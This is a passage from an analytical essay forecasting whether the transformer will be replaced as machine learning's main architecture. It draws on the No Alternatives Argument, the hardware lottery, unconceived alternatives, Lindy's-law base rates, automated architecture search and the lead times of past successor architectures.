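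The theorem is that under these assumptions $P(T\mid F)>P(T)$, so the failed search confirms H. To see why, let $y_k$ be the prior probability of $k$ alternatives, $t_k$ the probability that H is adequate if there are $k$, and $q_k$ the probability of failure if there are $k$, averaged over the levels of difficulty. The proof then comes down to one line:

$$P(T,F)-P(T)\,P(F)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,k} y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(q_i-q_k)$$

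The left side is positive exactly when failure raises the probability of H. Each term on the right compares two possible numbers of alternatives. The smaller number has $t$ and $q$ at least as high as the larger one does, so no product of the two brackets is negative, and the fifth assumption guarantees that at least one is positive. Adequacy and failure are both more likely when there are few alternatives, so learning of the failure raises the probability of adequacy.

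A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many alternatives. Only a skeptic who is certain that the number is infinite can escape it.

Arguing from a lack of alternatives has worked at least once in physics. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, writing for general readers, recall that theorists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, because there seemed to be no alternative to the Higgs model. Experimenters at CERN eventually found the particle, but one success doesn't show how often such arguments fail.

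### Few alternatives or a hard search

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose that zero, one or three alternatives are equally likely. The search is also equally likely to be easy, finding each alternative with probability 0.5, or hard, finding each with probability 0.05. Each of the six combinations has a prior probability of 16.7%.

With no alternatives, the search is bound to fail. With one, it fails with probability 0.5 if it is easy and 0.95 if it is hard. With three, the probabilities are $0.5^3=0.125$ and $0.95^3=0.857$. The average over the six combinations is 0.739. Multiplying each prior by its probability of failure and dividing by 0.739 gives the probabilities after a failed search:

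| Alternatives | Easy search | Hard search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 22.6% | 45.1% |
| One | 11.3% | 21.4% | 32.7% |
| Three | 2.8% | 19.3% | 22.2% |
| Total | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% |

After the failed search, the probability that no alternative exists rises from 33% to 45%, and the probability that the search was hard rises from 50% to 63%. The failure nearly rules out three alternatives with an easy search, but it makes three alternatives with a hard search slightly more likely.

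Dawid and colleagues raise this problem. Failure to find an alternative may support H, but it may more strongly support the idea that the problem is too complicated for current science. Suppose that with $k$ alternatives H has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of being the adequate one. Then the failed search raises the probability of H from 58% to 67%, which is less than it raises the probability that the search is hard. They also warn that such comparisons depend on how one measures support. In the table, the probability of a hard search rises by more percentage points than the probability that no alternatives exist (13 against 12), but the latter rises more in proportion to its starting value.

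The argument's strength therefore depends on its inputs. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (Menon, 2018) objects that the theorem guarantees some confirmation but not a significant amount. *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (Dawid, 2021) replies that a successful research field can plausibly supply the priors needed for a significant effect. The example is consistent with both positions, since a failed search would raise the forecaster's belief that no alternative exists from 33% to 62% if the search were known to be easy, but only to 36% if it were known to be hard.

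A physicist who wants to know whether H is right can blame a failed search on its difficulty and still think that alternatives exist. For a forecaster, that difficulty is itself a reason to expect nothing soon. Before the first search, the chance that it will find at least one alternative is 26%. After it fails, the chance that a second search of the same length and difficulty will succeed is only 12%. The forecast falls by more than half, although the probability that some alternative exists falls only from 67% to 55%.

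The lower forecast assumes that difficulty stays the same. If new tools made the second search easy, whatever the first had been, its chance of success would be 36%, which is higher than before the first failure. So a forecaster who relies on the long record of failure has to ask whether the conditions of the search are about to change. (Finding an alternative is also only the start, since developers would still have to adopt it.)

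### From theories to architectures

An architecture is not true or false, so something else has to replace empirical adequacy. One option is the claim that the transformer is the best possible architecture. If $Y$ is the number of better architectures, the claim means that $Y$ is zero, so the number of alternatives determines by definition whether the claim is true.

This answers most of an objection from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*. He sees no reason why a scientific theory should be less probable if it has a million possible rivals than if it has a hundred. He argues that supplying a reason requires either trusting scientists' skill at choosing theories, which is already non-empirical evidence, or treating theories like lottery tickets with equal chances. The proof therefore can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept such evidence.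 This objection is serious for physics, but whether a design is the best depends on how many better designs exist.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ruling out a rival makes some of the remaining theories less probable, but his calculation counts the same evidence twice. Ten theories start at 10% each, and a background hypothesis is true if and only if one of the first five is. Ruling out the first theory lowers the background hypothesis from 50% to 44%, and he then lowers the other four theories in that group to just under 10% because of this drop. But the drop is itself a result of ruling out the first theory, and ordinary conditioning puts all nine remaining theories at 11.1%. He is still right that evidence against a rival can also count against the favorite. If recurrent models failed at some task because of a flaw in next-token prediction, transformers trained in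 the same way would have the flaw too.

If the hypothesis is instead that the transformer will stay dominant, the definition no longer helps. Developers may leave a better architecture unused even after somebody publishes it, as Rush suggested when discussing his bet with Frankle. More alternatives would still make continued dominance less likely, but perhaps not by much.

The first of the five assumptions does not hold either. Someone who already knew how many better architectures exist would still learn something about the transformer's future from a failure to find one, because the failure suggests that the search is hard, and a hard search delays any successor. Similarly, heavy spending on transformers both keeps them in use and draws people away from looking for rivals. These two connections make a failed search better evidence that the transformer will last, but not that it is the best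 design.

Counting the alternatives is harder still. Dawid and colleagues let scientists decide what counts as a distinct theory, but offer two guidelines. Theories that make exactly the same predictions count as one, and so do theories that differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. The argument for the Higgs particle worked at this coarse level. Physicists were confident of the general mechanism without particularly trusting any specific model of it.

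There is no agreed rule for how much two designs must differ to count as separate architectures. If every change in the spacing of attention layers makes a new architecture, the alternatives number in the millions and researchers have certainly found some. If only a design without attention counts, there may be few alternatives and the search may well have failed. Linear attention and Mamba-2 differ by little more than a decay factor, so counting them as one alternative or two is a matter of taste. The way of counting has to stay the same throughout the argument, as does the standard for a candidate.

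The difficulty of the search and the number of alternatives may not be independent either. A larger space of possible designs could hold more good ones and also be harder to search. If we change the example so that a single alternative always comes with an easy search and three alternatives always come with a hard one, a failed search raises belief in no alternative from 33% to 42%. It also raises belief in three alternatives from 33% to 36%, while belief in exactly one falls. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a generalization of the main theorem that does not need independence, so the argument can still hold. But a failed search can leave a forecaster unsure whether there are no alternatives or many.

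Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the priors on the record of similar theories. If a research program has repeatedly produced theories that went on to pass their tests, its problems probably have few alternative solutions, since otherwise scientists would often have settled on the wrong one. In machine learning, this reasoning makes it more likely that the transformer has a better alternative, since the transformer was itself a better alternative to recurrent networks.

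Eva and Hartmann show that, by the same mathematics, the lack of a good argument for a claim can be evidence against it, though Menon disputes the analogy. Eva and Hartmann add that anyone who reasons this way must also consider missing arguments for the opposite claim. In the transformer's case, we lack both a convincing successor and a convincing argument that the transformer can't be beaten.

### The hardware lottery

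All of this assumes that researchers have looked for alternatives, and there is good reason to think they have looked hard in some places and hardly at all in others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than other ideas.

Her main example is deep neural networks. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They had deep convolutional networks, a design for images, in the 1980s. Yet the field did not widely accept deep networks as promising until about three decades later. Ordinary processors handle instructions one at a time and pass data through a narrow channel to memory, which made networks with many layers impractical to train. Graphics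 chips, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at the large matrix multiplications that networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks cumbersome to write. Someone surveying AI in 1985 would have found a great deal of effort but little sign that neural networks would take over, partly because of these languages.

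Hooker argues that the problem is likely to get worse as chips become more specialized. Capsule networks, which researchers proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses in how convolutional networks handle rotation and the arrangement of parts, run reasonably well on ordinary processors. Their performance collapses on graphics chips and on Google's TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication. A disappointing result on today's chips is therefore weak evidence about how good an idea is. But this example doesn't show that capsule networks would have become a successor on other hardware, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether any given idea would have succeeded there.

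The transformer's rise fits the pattern, since recurrent networks leave much of a graphics chip idle during training. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could now lead the field to neglect other models, such as text diffusion. That example is slightly awkward because a diffusion model can use a transformer as its network, but the worry applies more strongly to designs that share less with the transformer. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, goes further and blames the economics of graphics chips for a "structural monoculture" in AI. This preprint by an independent researcher argues largely from the varied structure of the brain, which is a reason to try other designs but not evidence that the field has passed over a better one.

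In the worked example, the hardware lottery is a reason to give more weight to the possibility that the search is hard. It may even create blind spots that repeated searching would not remove. If a hard search could never find anything, confidence that no alternative exists could not rise above 50%, however long the search went on.

The natural reply is that a better architecture would now bring enormous rewards, which draw people to search for one. Hooker herself reports that machine learning publications had grown exponentially over 30 years, and that the profits from deep learning had attracted many chip startups and pushed large companies to design their own chips. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, and his critics disagree about whether somebody would already have found a better paradigm if there were one. Researchers also don't have to take the hardware as given. *First Tragedy,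 then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would also help to create a market for them. Gu and Dao took a more modest step with their algorithm for Mamba, which adapted the design to existing chips.

This reply is strong for one kind of alternative, a design that runs well on today's chips, shows its advantage in small models and saves much of the computing bill. Such a design would be worth a fortune, and thousands of people are in a position to find it, so their failure to do so would be real evidence that few exist. But commercial incentives don't support the search for every kind of design equally. According to Hooker, a chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers build for models that already have a market. Most of the startups she describes wanted to make deep networks faster.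 Hardware without an immediate commercial use is hard to fund, so a design that needed such hardware would benefit much less from the industry's growth.

However, the hardware lottery makes a replacement less likely in the near term. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. A successor that needed its own chips would have to wait for them, even if someone published the design tomorrow. The wait could be much shorter if suitable chips already existed for another purpose, as they did for neural networks.

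Physicists have had a similar argument about how concentrated research should be. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that any account of scientific method should consider the psychological and social forces on research. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, argues that relying too heavily on non-empirical evidence makes science less reliable, and gives string theory as an example. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, replies that taking such evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programs, not to suppress them. That seems right for AI architectures too, since further years without a rival would provide almost no evidence about whether one exists if laboratories had stopped looking. Machine learning has an advantage over string theory because anyone with enough computing power can build a rival architecture and test it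 directly.

### Unconceived alternatives

Even a wide search covers only the designs that somebody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that science in general has a similar limit. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than its rivals, but they can compare it only with rivals they have thought of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. Physicists in 1850, for instance, could not compare Newton's account of gravity with general relativity. From this record, Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position, an argument he calls the New Induction.

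This differs from ordinary uncertainty among known options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2009) gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only this can't tell how many of each the person bought, but can list every possibility. Kyle Stanford worries about possibilities missing from the list. Someone who spreads 100% of their belief over the known architectures has assumed that no architecture is missing.

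*Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2022) reports that some critics of the New Induction insist that particular circumstances explain why past scientists missed their successors' theories. If so, their record need not apply to people in better circumstances. Lyons, in *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, raises three criticisms of the argument and its evidence and concludes that in its present form it does not threaten realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, argues that if past failures of imagination undermine scientific theories, a parallel induction over the history of philosophy undermines philosophical positions, including the antirealism that Stanford's argument is supposed to support.

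The philosopher Dellsén defends realism by distinguishing absence of evidence from evidence of absence, so the debate again depends on the quality of the search. On the other side, Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends the New Induction against the charge that it is a distraction and thinks it reveals something deep about science.

Mizrahi's objection hardly matters for architectures, because we can suspect that engineers have missed something without a general theory of scientific truth. The point about circumstances is more relevant. Machine learning has far more researchers and computing power than it had in 1990, and researchers can now try a new idea in days. But they share chips, software and training methods to an unusual degree, so they may all miss the same ideas.

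It is also unclear which missed alternatives should count. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that the induction needs a notion of a "relevant" alternative, and that no simple version of that notion makes the induction as strong as it first appears. An alternative might be relevant because it was objectively probable, or because scientists of the time, or of today, would have judged it probable. For example, a full description of the transformer would have been of little use in 1990, since no computer of the time could have trained a large one. Counting it as an alternative that researchers of 1990 failed to conceive makes them look less imaginative than they were. But leaving it out would also be odd, because a forecaster in 1990 looking 30 years ahead needed to allow for exactly this kind of design.

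Stanford's argument and the No Alternatives Argument can be combined, because Stanford's bears on the prior and the other on how to update it after a failed search. Suppose the history of science persuades a forecaster to start with only a 10% chance that no better architecture exists, and the forecaster splits the other 90% equally between there being one better architecture and there being three. If the same search as before fails, the 10% rises only to 15%, so the forecaster remains confident that a better architecture exists. But the chance that the next search of the same length and difficulty will find one is 18%, down from 35% for the first search.

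## How often machine learning has changed its main architecture

Forecasters can use a lack of candidates only to adjust a forecast they already have. The worked examples so far started from a 20% chance of replacement within ten years, a number chosen for illustration. The obvious way to get a better starting estimate is to count how often the field has replaced its main architecture, but there are only about four changes to count, and people can reasonably dispute three of them.

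### The record since 2012

Image recognition changed first, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in 2012. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a picture. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) reports an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks were already decades old, but *Vision Transformer with Convolutions Architecture Search* (2022) notes that they became dominant only with AlexNet and VGG, a deeper network that followed. This entry is disputable because most earlier vision systems relied on hand-designed features. The change was therefore a switch to learned features, which is closer to a new paradigm than to one neural architecture replacing another.

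Translation followed in 2014, when researchers showed that recurrent networks could translate whole sentences. Here too, the method they replaced, statistical machine translation, was not a neural network. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) counts the words in paper titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Mentions of statistical machine translation rise in the early 2000s, then decline as neural translation takes over. The usual recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) ranks algorithms by how central they are to papers at the ACL conference. The LSTM first appears in 2013 with a low rank, peaks after 2015 and declines from 2019, so its time at the top was short.

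Nobody disputes the next entry, that transformers replaced recurrent networks in language. *D3* (2022) compares the abstracts of ACL papers from 2017 and 2021. In 2021, 90 papers mentioned "bert", a transformer that Google released in 2018, and 64 mentioned "transformers". Neither term was popular in 2017, and "lstm" and "recurrent" had become less common by 2021. Recurrent networks also make up few downloads of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) finds that LSTMs and a close relative made up 0.4% of downloads from Hugging Face up to 2022 and 0.2% in 2025.

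Transformers then spread to vision. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) already claimed that they had undermined the dominance of convolutional networks, but the later evidence is less clear. Méndez Isla and colleagues searched 4.9 million publications for the names of techniques and found that the share mentioning convolutional networks levelled off and then fell after 2021. But that is a share of all machine-learning papers, so a surge in papers about language models would lower it even if every vision laboratory still used convolutional networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers for Fashion MNIST Classification* (Bouzidi et al., 2024) counts papers on image classification and finds vision transformers gaining on ResNet, VGG and other convolutional designs. It counts each convolutional design separately, so it can't show which family leads. In the downloads that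 Longpre and colleagues measured, the share of convolutional networks fell from 11.3% in 2023 to 8.8% in 2025, so they have declined but not disappeared as the LSTM did.

| Field | Change | Date | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Convolutional networks replace hand-designed features | 2012 | The old method was not a neural architecture |
| Translation | Recurrent networks replace statistical translation | 2014 | The old method was not a neural architecture |
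| Language | Transformers replace recurrent networks | 2017 | None |
| Vision | Transformers displace convolutional networks | About 2021 | Convolution remains common, and the winner was not new |

Looser definitions produce much longer lists. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) tracks a set of language tasks from 2012 to 2021 and counts a shift whenever researchers start to solve a task within a different paradigm. A paradigm here is a general way of posing a task, such as choosing a label or writing out the answer as text. The paper finds that shifts have become more frequent, especially since pretrained models arrived and researchers began recasting tasks to suit what those models do well. The count therefore rises in the same years that the architecture settled down. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) reports that 35% of papers at one major conference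 in 2020 mentioned language models, and 84% at another in late 2023. The field's work changed greatly over that period, but the transformer remained the underlying architecture.

Image generation is a similar case. After the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, diffusion-based networks went from under 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20% in about a year. Longpre and colleagues list diffusion as an architecture, but it is a way of training a network, and Stable Diffusion's original network was largely convolutional. Counting every shift of this size would give a change of main architecture every couple of years.

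### From a count to a probability

Forecasters often turn a count into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as $(S+1)/(n+2)$ after $S$ successes in $n$ trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the rule fails when the record is a stretch of time, because it isn't clear how long a trial should be. The transformer has gone about nine years without a successor. Counting those years as one trial gives a 33% chance of a change in the next nine years. Counting them as nine one-year trials gives 47%, and the chance approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

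They solve this by assuming that changes arrive at random, at an unknown but constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year. Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives each possible rate a weight proportional to $1/\lambda$. This is the only choice that stays the same whether time is measured in years or months, and it puts as much weight on rates between 0.01 and 0.1 as on rates between 0.1 and 1.

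Now count back from today to the $k$-th most recent change, $T$ years ago. For a given rate, the probability density of finding it there is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying by the prior leaves $\lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda T}$. If the rate were known, the chance of no change in the next $t$ years would be $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the possible rates gives

$$P(\text{no change in } t \text{ years})=\frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda (T+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^k$$

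If only the transformer counts as a change, $k=1$ and $T=9$, so the chance of another change within five years is 1 − 9/14, or about 36%. If the changes of 2012, 2014 and 2017 all count, $k=3$ and $T=14$, and the chance is about 60%.

The version with $k=1$ is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this can happen even if things don't become harder to replace as they age. If the failure rate is constant but unknown, long survival is evidence that the rate is low. For this reason alone, the five-year figure drops from 36% to 33% if 2027 passes without a change. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some kinds of things and not for others.

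| Changes counted | $k$ | $T$ | Chance of a change within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers in language (2017) | 1 | 9 | 36% |
| Also recurrent translation (2014) | 2 | 12 | 50% |
| Also convolutional vision (2012) | 3 | 14 | 60% |
| Also transformers in vision (2021) | 4 | 14 | 71% |

The gap between 36% and 60% comes almost entirely from the choice of cases. If three changes had arrived at even intervals of nine years, $k$ would be 3 and $T$ would be 27, and the formula would give 40%, so a longer list by itself changes the estimate little. The 60% figure depends on the cluster of three changes between 2012 and 2017, two of which are the ones in which a neural network replaced something else.

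The 60% also counts changes from two fields as if they had all happened in one. Vision and language had three changes between them over 14 years each, or 28 field-years, which gives a single field a 39% chance of changing within five years. The 39% is the right figure for forecasting whether language models will stop using the transformer, because the 60% is roughly the chance that at least one of the two fields changes.

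Sevilla and Erdil also discuss whether to count the earliest change. If someone chose to start the record at that change, it is not evidence about the rate. In their example, three large earthquakes in Chile give an exponent of 2, although their general recommendation to add an imaginary event would bring it back to 3. For architectures, the smaller exponent makes sense if 2012 was when neural networks first became the main method, since there was no dominant neural architecture before then to replace. The smaller exponent gives 46% instead of 60%. The correction doesn't work for a record with only one change, because an exponent of zero would mean that no change could ever happen.

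All these figures are based on the assumption that the coming years will resemble the past. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language processing for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The researchers described cycles in the field but also unprecedented developments, including changes in its benchmarks and shared software. If they are right, a rate from the mid-2010s, when a small team could retrain the best model on a new design, may not apply when the best models cost far more.

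### Alexander's nine years

The best-known use of this reasoning is Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. It responds to people who say that language models can't become AGI without a new paradigm, and that AGI must therefore be far away. Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The transformer is nine years old, so by Lindy's law the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years. There is a 25% chance that it comes within three years, which matches the formula (3/12). For an advance as large as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.

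In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the rule with the example of a walker who knows nothing about geysers. The walker finds one with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely (the formula gives 86%). If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. Alexander recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says it is better to understand the process when possible.

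We know something about when architectures change, and some of it is in Alexander's own essay. He argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stops, they will spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have. If he is right, the rate of change isn't constant. It is close to zero while transformers keep improving and jumps when they stall, so the forecast should depend mostly on when they will stall. This barely weakens his point about AGI, because AGI may not need a new paradigm if transformers never stall. It does suggest that a 25% chance of a new architecture within three years is too high.

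His list also mixes changes of different sizes. Human feedback and step-by-step reasoning are ways of training and using a model, and both work on an ordinary transformer. If the four landmarks since 2010 counted equally, the formula would give a 66% chance of another within five years. Alexander avoids this by asking only about advances as large as the transformer, but people judge the size of an advance in hindsight. If a descendant of Mamba, which came out in 2023, takes over in 2030, later lists will show an advance six years after 2017, within the nine years that now look empty.

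It is safer to date changes by when a design became dominant. If transformers became dominant around 2019, when the LSTM's influence began to fall, they have held that position for seven years, and their chance of losing it within the next five years is 42%.

Dating by publication also doesn't account for the time a new design needs to spread. Alexander expects it to spread quickly. He says the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and laboratories already have the computing power to train a new design at full size. That is plausible for a design that runs well on existing chips, though Rush expected the years of planning behind a large training run to slow adoption. If spreading took two years, a design that nobody has published yet would have to appear by late 2029 to be dominant by late 2031. On Alexander's numbers, the chance of that is 25% rather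 than 36%.

In January 2019, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review for the same study that every decade had seen a heated contest between ideas until everyone suddenly converged on one. By Alexander's dating, deep learning was then nine years old, as the transformer is now, and Lindy's law would have given it a 46% chance of being over by today. It has continued, which isn't surprising for an outcome with a 54% chance. This is only one case, but it shows that people can be wrong when they sense that a change is due.

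### Measuring time by research effort

Research effort may be a better unit than years for measuring how often the main architecture changes, because far more people work on machine learning now than in 2017. If research produces new architectures, one should be more likely to appear in a year in the late 2020s than in a year in the late 2010s. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite growth of 24.3% a year in machine-learning papers in engineering, and an OECD estimate of 23% a year since 2015 for AI papers in general. At these rates, output doubles in a little over three years.

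Suppose that effort doubles every three years exactly. Taking the effort per year in 2017 as the unit, and leaving out a constant that cancels, the research done from 2017 to 2026 comes to $2^{9/3}-1=7$. The research in the next five years comes to $2^{14/3}-2^{9/3}=17.4$. The coming five years would therefore contain about two and a half times as much research as the past nine. Lindy's law with effort in place of years gives a chance of no change of

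$$\frac{7}{7+17.4}=0.29$$

and so the chance of a change rises from 36% to 71%.

This large increase comes from one assumption, which fits the past poorly. By the same measure, the field has done about ten times as much research since 2017 as in the five years before. Convolutional networks were already dominant at the start of those five years, and two further changes followed, in 2014 and 2017. At the same rate per unit of research, there should have been about 20 changes since then. There have been none in language, and in vision a design that already existed has partly taken over. Even if the recurrent networks of 2014 are a poor comparison, the field has now done 14 times as much research since the transformer as it did between 2014 and 2017, without replacing it.

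One explanation is that researchers have used up the easy ideas. Another is that most of the added effort went into work other than the search for new architectures. Computer science accounts for only 28% of the papers that Méndez Isla and colleagues collected, with engineering at 23% and medicine at 15%, and a hospital that trains a network to read scans is not trying to invent an architecture. Either way, a unit of machine-learning research now yields fewer new architectures than it did, and the forecast depends on how fast this yield is falling. In the table, effort still doubles every three years and only the yield varies.

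| New architectures per unit of research | Chance of a change within five years |
|---|---|
| Constant | 71% |
| Halves every six years | 55% |
| Halves every three years | 36% |
| Halves every two years | 19% |

In the third row, the two trends cancel, so calendar time is the right measure. Alexander thinks this is usually the case, because fields gain researchers as their problems get harder and the time between advances stays about the same. But he thinks AI may advance faster, since its workforce has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon contribute to the research. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

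The record gives little support for that optimism. There were two changes in five years and then none in nine, which looks like a slowdown even when measured in calendar time. If changes still arrived at the earlier pace of 0.4 a year, nine years without one would have a probability of under 3%. The cases are too few and too disputed to settle much. Still, a 20% to 40% chance of a change within five years fits the record since 2017 better than a 60% or 71% chance does.

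### Automated search

The best reason to expect a faster rate is that AI systems can now search for architectures themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, ASI-Arch, in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. One language-model agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and tests it, and a third compares the results with those of related designs and writes up lessons for the next round. The agents can also look up about 150 notes that the researchers distilled from roughly 100 papers on linear attention.

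ASI-Arch started its search from DeltaNet, the linear-attention design that Gated DeltaNet is based on. It trained 1,773 variants at a tiny size, 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters and describe 105 of these as state of the art for that test. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours, or just over eight days on a hundred GPUs.

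ASI-Arch's best design averaged 0.97 percentage points more than DeltaNet over 14 tests, while Mamba-2, which people designed, gained 0.34. The best design gained 1.5 points on the tests that ASI-Arch had used during its search, but only 0.25 on six new tests. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, yet Alibaba chose it for Qwen3.5. Differences of less than a point at this size evidently don't reliably predict which designs developers will choose at full scale. The five finalists among the new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more peak memory, so some of the gain might vanish if every design had the same computing budget.

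Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the origin of each idea in the designs. Across all 1,773 designs, it traced 51.7% of the ideas to the human literature and 38.2% to lessons from the system's own experiments, and classed 10.1% as original. In the best 105 designs, only 6.6% were classed as original. The successful designs mostly combined familiar parts, especially gates (learned switches that control how much information passes) and convolutions, and rarely used unusual ones. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialized field, and it probably is, but it also means that the system was refining a known family of designs.

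ASI-Arch's set-up would have made a larger discovery difficult. It stops any run that trains at less than half the baseline's speed, which removes designs that don't suit today's chips. It also discards any design whose training error falls more than 10% below the baseline's, on the assumption that the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. That assumption will usually be right, but the rule would also discard a real improvement of that size. The main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Stronger models may well propose stranger designs, but these filters would still discard some of the most interesting ones.

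How much such systems should raise the forecast therefore depends on what counts as a replacement. If automated search doubled the rate of change from now on, the forecast would rise from 36% to 53%. A doubling is easy to believe for better linear-attention layers inside hybrids, since ASI-Arch found dozens of plausible variants in about 20,000 chip-hours and anyone with more chips can run a bigger search. For architectures outside the known families, ASI-Arch is evidence that automated experiments take little compute, not that they find such architectures. Raising the rate by a quarter, which would bring the forecast to 41%, seems generous until some system produces a design that people had not already partly described and that still outperforms existing designs at the size of a commercial model.

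## How early past successors could be seen

Machine learning has changed its main architecture only a few times, but each change is documented in dated papers. Those dates make it possible to estimate the detection rate, $d$, by working out when each successor took over and how many years earlier an informed observer could have pointed to it.

### Two lead times for five changes

How early a successor could be seen depends on what counts as seeing it. Convolutional networks existed for decades before they took over image recognition, and for most of that time few vision researchers expected them to. The table therefore measures from two points. An early ancestor is the first work with the central idea, and a recognizable candidate is the first version with a strong result on a task the field cared about.

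| Successor | Early ancestor | Recognizable candidate | Dominant | Lead from ancestor | Lead from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks in vision | 1980s | 2012 | 2014 | 25 years or more | 2 years |
| Recurrent networks in translation | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 19 years | 2 years |
| Transformers in language | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Transformers in vision | 2018 | 2020 | About 2021 | 3 years | 1 year |
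| Diffusion in image generation | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 years | 2 years |

In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA trained deep convolutional networks on graphics chips and won several image-recognition contests. But the standard test images were tiny, such as handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and most vision researchers doubted that the results would carry over to real photographs. In 2012 AlexNet, which used the same basic technique and was trained on 1.2 million photographs, won the ImageNet contest.

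Translation moved at a similar pace. Google began moving its translation service to a recurrent network in 2016. This was 19 years after the LSTM was published and two years after recurrent networks first translated about as well as statistical systems.

Parmar and colleagues used attention to generate images in 2018, and in 2019 Ramachandran and colleagues showed that it could also replace convolution in image recognition. But full attention compares every pair of pixels, and a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, which make about 2.5 billion pairs. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore limited each pixel's attention to a small neighborhood, which required special software. The vision transformer of October 2020 instead divided the image into 196 patches, which make only about 38,000 pairs, and processed them with a nearly standard transformer.

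Diffusion, though not an architecture, took about as long to spread. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the mathematics in 2015. In June 2020 Ho, Jain and Abbeel simplified the training so that the network only had to predict the noise added to an image, and the results began to rival the best existing method. Stable Diffusion brought the technique into general use in 2022.

The dates of dominance are rough, and moving one by a year changes the lead time by a year. Even so, an observer could not have seen a strong result on an important task five years before the successor became dominant in any of the five cases. In most cases an ancestor already existed by then, but it would have been one idea among hundreds.

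### From attention to the transformer

The transformer's history can be traced almost month by month. In September 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, which let it use every word of the original sentence while it wrote the translation. Attention looked like a fix for recurrent networks, and nearly everyone used it that way for three years.

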